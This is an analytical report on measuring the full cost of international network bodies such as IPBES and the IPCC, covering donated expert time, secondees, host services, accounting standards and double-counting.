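# Counting the true cost of international network bodies that run on seconded staff and national in-kind work

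## What a headline budget counts and leaves out

A network body is an international organization that has a small central staff and relies on national authorities or unpaid experts to do its main work. For example, scientists on university salaries might write its assessments, or officials from several ministries might examine another country's laws, while a secretariat arranges the meetings and edits the text. An inspectorate, by contrast, employs its own inspectors to check compliance. The best-known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to verify that states have not diverted material to weapons.

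Inspectorates and network bodies both publish a yearly figure for their budget or spending, called here the headline budget. An inspectorate's headline budget pays the people who do the inspecting, whereas a network body's pays mainly for people who organise the work of others. A network body with a budget of a few million may therefore rely on free labour worth several times as much, or on rather little, and the published figure alone does not show which.

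Governments have long known about this gap. When they were setting up IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, its *Draft financial procedures for the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* (2012) listed the missing items alongside cash: the person-years of seconded posts, the cost of housing the secretariat (which Germany was to cover), and members' in-kind support for meetings, translation and publications. The draft would also have had the head of the secretariat value in-kind contributions, but only "to the extent that they can be reliably measured", and measuring them reliably is most of the difficulty.

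### Four resources that arrive free

Secondees are the easiest in-kind contribution to count because each has a desk, a start date and a grade. A secondee is an official whom a government or agency lends to an international body while keeping the employment contract and usually paying the salary. Secondees can also make up a good deal of the total. *In-Kind Contributions* (2023), a survey by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) answered by thirteen international organisations, includes the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which treats seconded staff as an in-kind contribution and put in-kind revenue at 23% of its recognised revenue in 2019.

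Donated expert time is harder to count. It means the hours that experts give a body without pay from it, whether or not an employer pays them. A professor might draft a chapter during working hours on a university salary or unpaid in retirement, and in either case has little reason to keep a timesheet. Inspectorates also receive such help. The IAEA told ITU that it leaves the services of certain cost-free experts, invited speakers and trainers out of its revenue and discloses them only in the notes to its accounts.

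Host services are the offices, IT, personnel and accounting support that a host provides free or below cost. For instance, seven governments pay all or part of the rent on the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) premises in their countries. Office space can be valued using nearby market rents, but there is usually no market price for the time a host's payroll department spends on the hosted body's staff.

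The remaining resource, national in-kind work, never reaches the secretariat. A finance ministry may spend months compiling evidence for an international evaluation of its own country, or a national regulator may write the scientific review that the international body relies on. National budgets cover this work, often without a separate line for it, and the state would have spent some of the money anyway.

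### The two sums

Because of that difference in where the work happens, one total will not do. Body-level cost covers what the body itself uses:

Body-level cost = headline budget + (secondees × pay) + (experts × share of time × salary) + host services

System-wide cost goes on to include what states and firms do because the body exists:

System-wide cost = body-level cost + (national work × additional share)

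The additional share is the fraction of national spending that would not have occurred without the body. If a regulator would have reviewed a product for its home market anyway, and the international procedure only added a longer report and some meetings, only the meetings and the extra work on the report count as additional cost. If the share differs between countries or tasks, the analyst has to apply it to each item separately and add up the results.

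Suppose a body has a budget of 10 million, 10 secondees who cost their governments 200,000 each, 400 experts who each earn 80,000 and give 10% of their time, and free premises worth 1 million. Ten countries a year carry out national assessments that cost 500,000 each, and half of that spending is additional.

| Item (invented figures) | Calculation | Millions |
|---|---|---|
| Headline budget | | 10.0 |
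| Secondees | 10 × 200,000 | 2.0 |
| Donated expert time | 400 × 10% × 80,000 | 3.2 |
| Host services | premises | 1.0 |
| **Body-level cost** | | **16.2** |
| National assessments | 10 × 500,000 × 50% | 2.5 |
| **System-wide cost** | | **18.7** |

In the example, the body-level cost is 62% above the headline budget and the system-wide cost is 87% above it. Both percentages are uncertain because nobody has measured the 10% share of time. If the true share were 5% or 15%, the body-level cost would be 14.6 or 17.8 million. The additional share changes the system-wide total by even more, from 16.2 million at zero to 21.2 million at 100%. The headline budget and the number of secondees are on record, but the largest uncertainties come from the share of time and the additional share, which are usually the worst recorded.

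Counting people before money postpones part of the problem, because it needs no assumption about salaries. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work of one person employed full time for a year. The 400 experts amount to 40 FTE and the secondees to 10, so the body uses 50 FTE that it does not pay for. This count still depends on the share of their time that the experts spend on the body's work.

### What an hour is worth

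Sooner or later somebody wants a sum of money, and there are three defensible prices for the same donated hour.

Actual pay is what an employer spent on an expert's time. This is the right basis for a finance ministry that wants to know what its participation costs, and IPBES comes close to it by using a salary to price its experts' time. On this basis, a retired professor's chapter costs nothing because no employer paid for it, though it may be as good as a salaried expert's. Salary alone also understates what an employer pays, because it leaves out pensions and other employment costs.

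Replacement cost is what the body would pay to buy the resource itself. Several organisations in the ITU survey price lent staff this way. The OSCE estimates the extra cost of replacing secondees with international contract staff. The World Food Programme (WFP) generally takes its standard rate for a mid-level professional post and adds travel and a daily allowance. For specialists with no in-house equivalent, it uses what a contract on the open market would have cost. The World Health Organization (WHO) allows either the standard cost of an equivalent post or a comparable amount that the donor supplies, and the two may differ.

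The choice of how to price expert time can matter more than any error in the headcount. If an equivalent international post in the invented example cost 150,000, the same 40 FTE of expert time would cost 6 million instead of 3.2 million, and body-level cost would rise to 19 million. Replacement cost is the more natural basis for comparison with an inspectorate, because an inspectorate pays its staff international salaries. But it probably overstates what the body would spend in practice, since a body that had to pay for 40 FTE might well buy only 20. Even if it hired all 40, permanent employees would not have the range of 400 part-time specialists.

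Opportunity cost is the value of what the donated people or resources would otherwise have produced, such as the research a professor did not do or the domestic inspections that were delayed by a month. An economist would most like to know this value, because it shows whether the expert's time was better spent on the donated work than elsewhere. It is almost impossible to observe, though, and none of the thirteen organisations reported it. Actual pay can stand in for it if salaries reflect what people produce, but that assumption is weakest for a small ministry with a single qualified official, because the work lost in that official's absence may be worth far more than the salary.

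### Which contributions belong in the total

Before anyone can put a price on in-kind work, somebody must decide what to include. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC), the UNESCO body that coordinates ocean research and tsunami warning, faced this decision when its member states asked for a systematic way to report in-kind contributions. The first version of IOC's *Reporting on in-kind contributions*, from 2021–2022, proposed starting with formal arrangements with the commission: hosted offices, designated training centres, staff loans to the secretariat and the costs of hosting expert and regional meetings. Its sample entry was 144,109 US dollars from a Barbados government unit for a Caribbean tsunami information centre.

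The commission's financial advisory group added tests for unclear cases that a list of examples does not settle. They appear in IOC's *Report of the Chair of the Intersessional Financial Advisory Group* (2022) and in the 2022–2023 version of the working note, *Reporting on in-kind contributions*. A contribution counts only if it is necessary for the commission's objectives and the commission would have paid for it from its own budget had nobody provided it. National spending on taking part in programmes, where the beneficiaries are also national, is in principle excluded. Cash that the commission can spend itself is a separate category.

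These tests suit body-level cost well because they keep a state from claiming its whole marine research budget as a gift to the IOC. They do not measure additional cost, because they consider what the commission would have bought rather than what the state would have spent anyway. Suppose a government lends the commission a tsunami expert whom it would have employed at home regardless. The loan can pass the IOC tests, yet it adds nothing to that government's payroll. Now suppose a ministry spends half a million preparing for an international evaluation. The IOC tests exclude this spending because no secretariat would have paid for it and the country may benefit from the exercise, but if the ministry would not have done the work otherwise, the full amount is additional. A system-wide figure should therefore count the spending that international work causes, regardless of who benefits.

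The IOC method has other weaknesses. The second test is hypothetical, and a contributor has every reason to answer it generously. The commission equates market price with the contributor's own expenditure, which merges two of the bases above, and it confines that rule to contributions wholly dedicated to the commission. Valuing an official who gives it one day a week requires a rule for shares, which the note lacks. The form also doesn't ask for hours or evidence. When the commission repeated the exercise a year later, IOC's *Reporting on in-kind contributions for calendar year 2023* (2023) asked at a minimum for the country, the institution, the purpose, the amount and the currency. The results are contributors' own declarations, useful as a minimum figure for what states are willing to put in writing.

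### What the accounting standards require

Audited accounts do not necessarily fill the gap. Many international organisations follow the International Public Sector Accounting Standards (IPSAS), written by an independent board, the IPSASB. Those standards mostly let each organisation choose whether to count services it receives free.

IPSASB's *IPSAS 47* (2024) replaces its *IPSAS 23* (2024), first issued in 2006, for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026, with earlier use permitted. Under both standards, an organisation "may, but is not required to" recognise services in kind as revenue and as an asset. If it does, it records an equal expense as it uses the services (unless they go into building an asset), so revenue and spending rise together and the surplus stays the same.

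The change from IPSAS 23 to IPSAS 47 is in disclosure. Under IPSAS 23, the board encouraged organisations to describe the main classes of free services they received. Under IPSAS 47, it "strongly" encourages organisations that leave such services out of their accounts to describe them, particularly where the services are integral to operations. In both cases the information is qualitative, so an organisation can comply in full without publishing the hours received or their monetary value.

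IPSASB defends the option by arguing that organisations often lack control over free services and cannot value them reliably. This argument fits volunteers at a school, one of the board's own examples, well. It fits a network body less well, because the board also accepts that organisations may be able to measure professional services that are readily available on the market, and it expects a body that depends on a class of free services to be more likely to recognise them, though it does not require this.

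Practice under the older standard varied accordingly. In the ITU survey, which includes some answers from 2019 or 2020, the International Labour Organization (ILO) did not recognise free services at all. The International Organization for Migration disclosed major ones in units of service, without a value. ICAO published a value, but only in the notes. WFP recorded qualifying services as revenue. The UN refugee agency recognised a limited selection, including emergency experts who stayed three months or more. It said that donors were pressing it to recognise more, and that it was difficult to find a method that would pass an audit. Two bodies that received identical free help could therefore report quite different totals.

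For financial years from 1 January 2027, IPSASB's *Concessionary Leases and Other Arrangements Conveying Rights over Assets* (2024) requires a tenant on below-market terms to value its right to use the building at market rates, and it gives leases to international organisations as an example. If market rates are not readily available after a reasonable effort, the tenant uses what it actually pays and discloses that amount. Rent-free premises follow the same market-rate principle, according to an IPSASB staff summary, although some shared buildings and rights of access fall outside the lease rules. By contrast, recording the host's free IT and payroll work in the accounts remains optional.

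### How the same money gets in twice

Some accounts already include some free resources, so adding all such resources to every headline budget will overstate the total. Secondees are the most common source of this double-counting. ITU's draft *In-Kind Contributions Guidelines* (2023) classify a government's funding of an official's secondment to the union as a cash contribution, which ITU records as revenue with a matching expense. The Financial Stability Board also includes secondees in its accounts. If the invented body did the same, 2 million of its 10 million budget would already be secondees' pay, and the correct body-level cost would be 14.2 million.

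The same hours can also be counted twice. The ILO bars anyone from counting the same three months of staff time as a contribution to two projects. The same rule has to apply across the two sums, because an official who drafts a national assessment and also sits on the international panel has only one working week to divide between them. National figures also overlap with the headline budget when a ministry's reported cost of taking part includes its cash contribution to the body or air fares that the body refunds to its experts, since the headline budget already includes both.

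Under the new lease rules, a body's reported spending may start to include the value of premises that it previously left out. If a below-market lease carries no further obligation, the tenant records the whole concession as revenue at the start, so a ten-year lease can inflate a single year's income. The yearly depreciation charge is the better guide to cost. If the hypothetical body's premises came under these rules in 2027, its reported spending could rise from 10 million to about 11 million with no change in its premises or lease terms. An analyst who still added 1 million for the building would count it twice.

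## The biodiversity panel IPBES, which puts a price on donated expert time

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is an independent body that governments founded in 2012 to assess the state of nature and the options for protecting it. Scientists and other experts write its reports without pay from IPBES. A secretariat in Bonn organises the work, and government delegates approve each summary line by line.

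IPBES kept the 2012 draft rules' clause on reliable measurement in its *Financial procedures for the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services*, which bind the secretariat. The secretariat valued in-kind contributions for 2019 and 2020 in *Financial and budgetary arrangements for the Platform* (2021), a budget paper for member states. The paper gives separate figures for itemised gifts such as staff and meeting rooms, for unpaid experts' time, and for research and training that other organisations funded and IPBES describes as "catalysed" by its work.

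### How IPBES arrives at its estimate

To value expert time, IPBES counted 533 experts in 2019 and 498 in 2020. They include assessment authors, members of task forces, and members of two committees: the Bureau, which oversees administration, and the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees the science. IPBES assumed that each gave 10% to 20% of their time and priced a full year at 52,000 US dollars:

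(533 + 498) × 10% × $52,000 = $5.4 million

(533 + 498) × 20% × $52,000 = $10.7 million

Over the same two years, the IPBES trust fund received about $11.1 million in cash. The experts' time was therefore worth between half and nearly all of that amount. IPBES spent less than it received, about $8.2 million, and spending is the closer measure of what its work cost.

IPBES valued the time donated from 2014 to 2020 at $29.4–57.7 million, compared with $41 million in cash. Applying the same formula to its yearly headcounts, which total 5,586, gives $29.0–58.1 million. The difference is too small to matter, but the published upper figure should be exactly twice the lower one and is not, probably because the inputs were slightly different.

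The headcount is the most reliable of the three numbers in the formula, but it counts people who worked for only part of a year the same as those who worked all of it. For example, governments approved the Global Assessment, IPBES's report on nature worldwide, in May 2019. An author who stopped work on it then would add as much to that year's total as someone who worked until December.

### Pricing everyone at an average academic salary

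The $52,000 comes from *Paying the Professoriate*, a comparison of academic pay that Philip Altbach and others edited in 2012. IPBES used the mean salary for 28 countries that it considered representative of its members' geographical diversity. The salaries are adjusted for differences in local prices, using purchasing power parity.

Using one average spares IPBES from asking hundreds of people what they earn, and anyone can check the calculation. It also prevents a chapter written in Zurich from being valued more highly than an equally good one written in Nairobi. For a body that wants to show how much its experts contribute, this equal treatment is probably worth some loss of accuracy.

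Purchasing power parity works less well as a measure of what employers paid. Suppose a university pays a lecturer the equivalent of $20,000 at market exchange rates, in a country where prices are half the American level. At purchasing power parity her salary is $40,000, but her employer has spent only $20,000. The trust fund's cash is in ordinary dollars, so the two totals IPBES compares are in different units.

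Other errors lower the estimate. It omits employment costs, and an average academic salary may be too low for the senior people who lead assessments. The 28-country mean also may not reflect the mix of countries the experts come from. *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025), an external review of IPBES, found a perception that developing countries were often more poorly represented among the panel's experts. If that perception is accurate, more of the donated hours come from high-salary countries than the average implies. On balance, $52,000 more likely understates than overstates the cost to employers, but nobody can say by how much without the experts' nationalities and grades.

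The same budget paper gives two much higher prices for a year's work. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) lent the secretariat a programme officer at P-4, an experienced professional grade, and the paper lists this secondment at $180,600 a year. IPBES also proposed a new post at P-2, a junior professional grade, at a standard cost of $121,000. The paper thus values a year of an expert's time at less than a third of the price of the seconded officer's. Each price is defensible on its own, since academics and UN officials are on different salaries, but the difference matters when someone adds the two contributions together.

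The table below applies these prices and a range of time shares to the 1,031 expert-years in 2019 and 2020. The second row adds an illustrative 30% to the IPBES salary for employment costs.

| Cost of a full year | 5% of time | 10% of time | 20% of time | 30% of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52,000 (IPBES salary) | $2.7m | $5.4m | $10.7m | $16.1m |
| $67,600 (with 30% added) | $3.5m | $7.0m | $13.9m | $20.9m |
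| $121,000 (P-2 post) | $6.2m | $12.5m | $25.0m | $37.4m |
| $180,600 (P-4 secondee) | $9.3m | $18.6m | $37.2m | $55.9m |

Adding employment costs changes the result much less than doubling the share of time does. Using the cost of even a junior UN post instead of academic pay more than doubles the result. The last two rows are replacement costs, so they probably overstate what IPBES would spend.

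### The share of time and the "17 years"

IPBES cites no survey or timesheets for the 10–20% share, and applies it to everyone in every year. In 2020, when the pandemic moved most meetings online or into later years, IPBES's spending fell by 34%. The estimated value of expert time fell by only 7%, the same as the headcount, because the formula doesn't account for changes in how much each person worked.

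The time people give probably also varies widely by role. Stott and colleagues reported high workloads among authors and uneven support from their home institutions. When some authors could not participate fully, the rest of the team came under more pressure. This shifts hours between people and may leave the average roughly unchanged, but it makes the 10–20% range a poor guide to what any particular expert or employer contributes.

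An estimate from IPBES provides a rough check. Rob Spaull, its head of communications, told IPS in *IPBES Shoring up Private Sector Support for Biodiversity Science* that, by a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", the hours experts had given free to the Global Assessment over three years "added up to more than 17 years of work". The assessment had 145 authors. If each had given 10–20% of their time for three years, the total would be about 44 to 87 person-years, or two and a half to five times Spaull's figure.

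This looks like a contradiction, but Spaull did not explain whom he counted or how he converted hours into years. If he counted all 145 authors and meant working years, they gave just under 4% of their time on average, or about nine working days a year. That seems too little, because the assessment had at least three author meetings and IPBES planned its meetings at about five days each. Attendance alone would have taken more than half of those days and left very few for writing. If the 4% were right, the estimate for 2019 and 2020 would drop to about $2.1 million.

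He may instead have counted only some of the authors. Seventeen working years equals 28 to 57 people giving 10–20% of their time for three years.

Alternatively, he may have divided the hours by the length of a calendar year, which is 8,760 hours, whereas a full-time employee works about 1,750. The upper estimate of 87 working years comes to roughly 152,000 hours, or 17.4 calendar years. This is close to "more than 17", so the explanation is plausible, but it is a reconstruction and the match could be a coincidence. The interview therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 10–20% range. Having a few dozen authors keep a diary through one assessment would settle the question better than more arithmetic.

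### What belongs in IPBES's body-level cost

The itemised support is the least controversial addition. IPBES valued it at $1.8 million in 2019 and $1.6 million in 2020, using donors' own figures or the equivalent costs in its work programme. Most of it went to technical support units, which are small teams based at host institutions to coordinate an assessment or task force. The French foreign ministry also provided fundraising staff, valued at $279,800 a year. The totals already include UNEP's seconded officer, so adding secondees on a separate line would count that officer twice.

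Some of these values look more like standard rates than records of spending. Norway's support for one unit is listed as exactly $300,000 in 2019, 2020 and 2022, and UNESCO's support for another as exactly $150,000. IPBES's *Financial and budgetary arrangements for the Platform* (2023), a detailed costing of the work programme, also allows $150,000 a year for each unit, to cover one full-time professional and a part-time assistant, including travel. It assumes that the host will match this with a contribution of similar value, so IPBES would have to find the money elsewhere if the hosts withdrew.

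Most of the itemised support thus passes the IOC's test of whether the body would otherwise have paid for a contribution itself. Expert time passes less easily, because IPBES spent a total of $8.2 million in 2019 and 2020 and could hardly have found another $5.4–10.7 million for authors. But there would be no assessments without authors, so a body-level cost that left them out would omit IPBES's main resource. The IOC's stricter test is therefore better suited to a register of gifts than to a measure of cost.

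| 2019 and 2020 together | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Spending | 8.2 |
| Itemised support, including the secondee | 3.4 |
| Donated expert time, IPBES method | 5.4–10.7 |
| **Body-level cost** | **17.0–22.3** |

On this basis, IPBES cost between 2.1 and 2.7 times what it spent. Pricing expert time at the cost of a P-2 post raises the total to $24.1–36.6 million, or 2.9 to 4.5 times spending.

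These totals are incomplete. The financial procedures list Germany's housing of the secretariat as one of IPBES's resources, but the itemised list has no line for it. IPBES also gives no value for the work of its seven volunteer interns, who each worked full time for three to six months. Its description of the experts it counted does not mention the outside reviewers who comment on drafts. *Summary of the Twelfth Session of the Plenary* (Bansard, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recent assessment of business and biodiversity drew more than 6,000 comments, which its authors had to answer. At an hour per comment, the reviewers would have given about three and a half working years.

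Travel is another gap. IPBES generally pays fares only for participants from developing countries. For one author meeting in 2024, it budgeted for 162 participants and planned to support 80 of them at $3,750 each. If the other 82 cost as much to bring, they, their employers or their governments had to pay about $300,000.

### Why "catalysed" spending is a different kind of figure

The largest number in the 2021 paper is $59.5 million, the estimated value of activities in 2019 and 2020 that IPBES says it catalysed. This figure does not belong in the body-level cost, because IPBES did not receive this money or use most of what it bought. Including it would raise the total to $76.5–81.8 million, more than nine times what IPBES spent.

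About $56 million of the sum was for research, mostly through calls for proposals from the European Union and BiodivERsA, a European network of research funders. Some calls had a clear link to IPBES, such as one for $6 million on knowledge gaps that its pollinator assessment had identified. The largest, at $30 million, was on biodiversity and climate change, and its entry in the list does not explain the connection to IPBES. Research funders would probably have spent much of this money on biodiversity anyway, perhaps on different questions. In that case IPBES mostly redirected existing spending, and only additional spending counts towards system-wide cost.

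The case for counting the remaining $3.3 million or so as system-wide cost is stronger. It paid for capacity-building, including helping countries set up national platforms for IPBES and take part in its work, which would have had little purpose if IPBES did not exist. Most of this spending could reasonably count, provided that none of it also appears among the itemised gifts.

Fundraisers can use the catalysed total as evidence of influence, but as a measure of cost it would make IPBES look more expensive each time a funder took its advice. It also omits work that belongs in the system-wide figure. Each member state names a national focal point, an official who may nominate authors, coordinate the national review of drafts and promote the finished reports at home. Stott and colleagues described these officials as critical to how IPBES functions and found that their resources varied widely,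 but IPBES does not price their time in its estimates. If each of the 153 member states that Bansard and colleagues counted in February 2026 gave a tenth of one official's year, the total would be about 15 full-time equivalents.

### Later versions of the estimate

Two years later, IPBES used the same method in its *Dispositifs financiers et budgétaires pour la Plateforme* (2023), the French edition of the budget paper for the 2023 meeting of member states. It counted 775 experts in 2022 and valued their time at $4.0–8.0 million, using the same salary and the same 10–20%. Itemised support added $1.8 million. Donated time since 2014 totalled $36.2–72.4 million, compared with $52.1 million in cash, and this time the total agrees with the formula. The catalysed figure had nearly doubled to $113.3 million for 2022 and 2023, more than twice all the cash IPBES had received in nine years.

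The salary figure still came from the 2012 book, so the estimate was getting further from current pay. If academic salaries had risen by 2% a year for ten years, the 2022 rate would have been about $63,000 and the donated time would have been worth $4.9–9.8 million.

The formula also works for a single report. The assessment of the links between biodiversity, water, food and health took 165 experts three years and cost more than $1.5 million, according to Down To Earth's *IPBES plenary*. Using IPBES's figures for salary and share of time, the experts' donated time would be worth another $2.6–5.1 million.

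IPBES was still reporting expert contributions in February 2026, when its executive secretary presented the 2025 figures to member states. The account by Bansard and colleagues mentions in-kind contributions from experts and institutions but gives no value or method for them, so it does not show whether IPBES still uses the $52,000 salary. The United States had by then announced its withdrawal, and the chair asked members to help raise $2.5 million a year to close a funding gap. Member states responded with a decision urging governments to give both cash and in-kind support. An earlier review by Stott and colleagues, which its panel members wrote unpaid, had recommended that IPBES seek more in-kind contributions and give them full recognition.

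## The climate panel IPCC, whose national support can be traced only in part

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research much as IPBES assesses nature, with unpaid authors and summaries that governments approve. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP founded the panel in 1988. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. A task force writes the methods countries use to count their emissions.

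IPBES estimates the value of what its experts and hosts contribute. The IPCC's budget papers name most of the panel's contributors but don't give the value of their contributions, so anyone estimating the panel's cost has to combine budget footnotes, an American audit and guesses about authors' hours.

### What the trust fund pays for

Governments and a few international organisations contribute voluntarily to the IPCC Trust Fund. Most of the money helps people from developing countries and former communist economies attend meetings. The rest pays for a small secretariat in Geneva, conference costs, translation and publicity.

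In October 2025, the IPCC's *Trust Fund Programme and Budget* (2025) proposed 10.4 million Swiss francs (CHF) for 2025 and 12.1 million for 2026. Governments approved both budgets that month, according to the IPCC's *Draft Report of the Sixty-Third Session* (2026). But preliminary figures in the IPCC's *Fundraising for the IPCC Trust Fund* (2026) show that the fund spent only CHF 6.9 million in 2025 and received 3.8 million. Using the approved budget to measure the 2025 cash cost would therefore overstate it by half.

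The budget paper also lists resources outside the fund. WMO pays the panel's secretary and UNEP pays the deputy secretary. IPBES put the cost of an experienced but less senior UN officer at $180,600 a year, so these two posts probably cost well over $360,000 a year. Governments also host meetings. Four governments support a data centre, and twelve support the offices that assist the working groups. The paper's only reference to the report authors' time is that countries and organisations "make experts available".

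An annex lists 22 in-kind contributions for the first half of 2025. Each entry gives the contributor, the activity and a type, such as hosting or salary, but no value, so a week's use of a conference hall and six months of running an office each count as one contribution. In October 2025, some governments asked for a fuller list that would include the staff they provide to support units. That list would show who contributes, and a headcount could at least be used to estimate the cost of the staff.

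Much of the travel is missing as well. When the Bureau, the panel's elected scientific leadership, met in Geneva in February 2026, 18 of the 62 participants received help with travel costs, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026). The budget allows CHF 4,000 per journey. At that rate, travel for the other 44 would have cost their employers or governments up to CHF 176,000, though some may have lived nearby.

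### How the route of payment decides what is visible

The technical support units coordinate the reports, as their counterparts at IPBES do, and are probably the largest item outside the fund apart from the authors. Governments pay for these units in different ways, and the method largely determines whether the public can see how much they pay.

Support for the unit in Malaysia, which serves the working group on limiting climate change, is the easiest to trace. Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States gave money to the trust fund specifically for this unit, and the October 2025 paper added CHF 904,508 to that year's budget to pass the money on. The sum combines contributions from 2023, 2024 and 2025, so it is not an annual running cost. The total budget hardly changed, because the secretariat cut or postponed other items.

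The same unit also appears in the annex of in-kind contributions, under a heading stating that the trust fund gave no financial support for the items listed. The annex covers only January to June, and Malaysia may well have provided premises or staff of its own. But anyone who valued the whole unit as an in-kind contribution and added that value to the fund's spending could count part of the unit's cost twice.

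Japan's support for the emissions task force's unit is harder to find. Until 2013, the table of contributions included these payments, which had reached CHF 28 million since the panel began. Since 2014 the IPCC has treated them as a pass-through, money that the fund receives and forwards without counting it as income. They now appear only in a note below the table. Japan paid CHF 990,930 this way in 2024, equal to 19% of the contributions in that year's table.

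This change also distorts the trend. The table's total falls from CHF 7.1 million in 2013 to 4.4 million in 2014, but Japan still paid 1.2 million for the unit in 2014, so almost half of the apparent fall comes from the change in accounting. The payments outside the table add up to CHF 13.3 million from 2014 to 2024.

China, France, the Netherlands and Singapore host units for the other two working groups, and for these the annex gives only the countries' names. The money may well appear in each country's accounts, but finding it would take a separate search in each.

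A similar problem affects the services that WMO provides to the secretariat. In 2025 the trust fund paid WMO CHF 150,000 for administrative support, and WMO provided more of it free. The October paper proposed paying CHF 450,000 in 2026, and described the extra 300,000 as covering a portion of the services that WMO had previously provided in kind. If the work stayed the same, the headline budget would rise by CHF 300,000 but the body-level cost would not change. The United Nations made a similar change on a larger scale when it replaced free national officers with paid posts.

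Several governments wanted an explanation for the increase, and a WMO official joined the budget talks to provide one. The outcome is unclear. In its March 2026 projections, the secretariat put the allocation at CHF 300,000 a year and called it "unchanged". That equals the total WMO charged for administration, IT and utilities in the 2025 budget, so governments may have rejected the increase. But the figure could also refer to the additional payment alone.

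### What an audit of American support found

The most thorough attempt to trace one country's support is *International Climate Change Assessments* (2011), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. It found that the United States provided $31.1 million for the IPCC over fiscal years 2001 to 2010, in 2010 dollars. The State Department paid $19.0 million of this into the trust fund, and the other $12.1 million went to a support unit.

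Thirteen federal agencies contributed to the support unit through the National Science Foundation. The foundation funded a consortium of universities, which managed the budget of the unit, by then at Stanford University. The trust fund's accounts would therefore have shown only about three-fifths of American support. GAO couldn't find the full amount in any budget document or on the agencies' websites, and the agencies generally didn't have to report it to Congress.

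Even the officials who handled the money miscounted it. Figures the State Department gave a congressional committee in 2010 wrongly included about $3.5 million that had passed through the IPCC's account to a separate climate-observation programme. Japan's payments present the opposite problem, because they support the IPCC's work but are missing from the total. Whether pass-through money belongs in the cost depends on who finally uses it, and a table of contributions may not show that. The committee had also received figures that listed one year's support-unit funding under the wrong year.

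GAO recommended a consolidated annual figure, and the agencies agreed to publish one in an existing report to Congress. But the audit covered only financial support. GAO noted that more than 800 scientists and other experts had volunteered for the next assessment, but it did not estimate the value of their time. Any pay that staff received from American universities and agencies while working on IPCC chapters would be in addition to the $31.1 million.

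| Support unit | Who paid | Route | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-funded unit | 13 US agencies | Science foundation and university consortium | $12.1m for 2001–2010, found by GAO |
| Malaysia's unit | Five governments | Earmarked gifts to the trust fund | CHF 904,508 in the 2025 budget |
| Japan's unit | Japan | Forwarded by the trust fund | CHF 990,930 for 2024, in a note |
| Units for the other two working groups | China, France, the Netherlands, Singapore | Direct hosting | Names only |

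These partial figures give a rough cost for a unit. American funding averaged about $1.5 million a year from its start in 2003 to 2010, ranging from $0.5 million to $2.1 million. Japan's payments have averaged CHF 1.2 million a year since 2014 and may not cover everything its unit uses. If a unit costs CHF 1–2 million a year, the three working groups and the task force together cost CHF 4–8 million a year. The true figure could be higher, because each now has at least two host countries, which may run separate offices.

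### Estimating the authors' time

The UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC* (2025), written for scientists considering a role, describes what each kind of author does but gives no figures for their hours or pay.

In *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey*, Connors, Pirani and colleagues (2023) put 80 questions to 234 authors and review editors who worked on the 2021 report on the physical science, and received 152 replies. They did not ask how many hours respondents had worked. Respondents described exhaustion, calls in the middle of the night and extra work when colleagues stopped contributing partway through. The survey probably missed most of those who had dropped out, so even if the questions had covered hours, the average would have been too high.

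The survey report does give a reliable headcount and dates, which are enough to make an estimate with IPBES's method of multiplying people by time and salary. There were 31 coordinating lead authors, who ran the chapters, 167 lead authors, and 36 review editors, who checked that the authors dealt properly with comments. They first met in June 2018, and governments approved the report 38 months later, in August 2021. The report also lists 615 contributing authors, who supplied text, figures or data for particular sections, but 135 of them were already counted as lead or coordinating lead authors, which leaves 480 to add.

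The time shares below are assumptions and average about 15%, the middle of IPBES's range, across the 234 core participants. The last column uses an illustrative $100,000 for salary and employment costs, because 59% of the authors came from developed countries and the $52,000 that IPBES uses is probably too low for them.

| Role | People | Assumed time | Person-years | At $52,000 | At $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
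| Coordinating lead authors | 31 | 30% for 38 months | 29 | $1.5m | $2.9m |
| Lead authors | 167 | 15% for 38 months | 79 | $4.1m | $7.9m |
| Review editors | 36 | 5% for 38 months | 6 | $0.3m | $0.6m |
| Other contributing authors | 480 | 10 working days each | 22 | $1.1m | $2.2m |
| **Total** | **714** | | **136** | **$7.1m** | **$13.6m** |

On these assumptions, this one report's authors gave time worth roughly $7–14 million, and a lead author worked about 830 hours in total. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, an account of the panel's March 2026 meeting, refers to researchers who volunteer "hundreds of hours" on the reports. Half the assumed time would fit that description just as well if it means hours per report, and even twice the assumed time would fit if it means hours per year. The estimate could therefore easily be wrong by a factor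 of two in either direction.

The estimate also omits the outside reviewers, the officials who comment on drafts and negotiate the summary, and the chapter scientists who help authors with literature and comments. It excludes work after August 2021, although many authors went on checking the text until production finished in July 2022.

A survey of the hours spent on an earlier report would not solve the problem, because the workload has since changed. Connors and colleagues found that review comments on this working group's report had risen by more than 260% since the 2007 edition, and every comment requires a written reply. Adding a question about hours to the next survey would cost almost nothing.

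The IPCC appointed 664 authors in August 2025 for the current round of reports. If they give 15% of their time, valued at IPBES's salary figure, their work is worth about $5.2 million a year, or roughly CHF 4 million at 0.8 francs to the dollar. The secretariat expects to spend CHF 8.8 million in 2026 if it makes no special cuts. Adding the authors' work and CHF 4–8 million for support units gives a body-level cost of about CHF 17–21 million, around twice the cash spending. This total excludes the two senior posts, the data centre, WMO's free services and premises, and authors' work on reports outside the three working groups' main volumes. It may also count a little of the Malaysian unit twice.

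### After the United States stopped paying

The United States supplied about 40% of trust fund contributions over the ten years GAO covered, and 27% (CHF 1.4 million) in 2024. The table shows no American payment in the first half of 2025. By the end of March 2026, the budget was under significant pressure following the US withdrawal, according to Table.Media's *IPCC: Plenary session ends with many unanswered questions* (2026).

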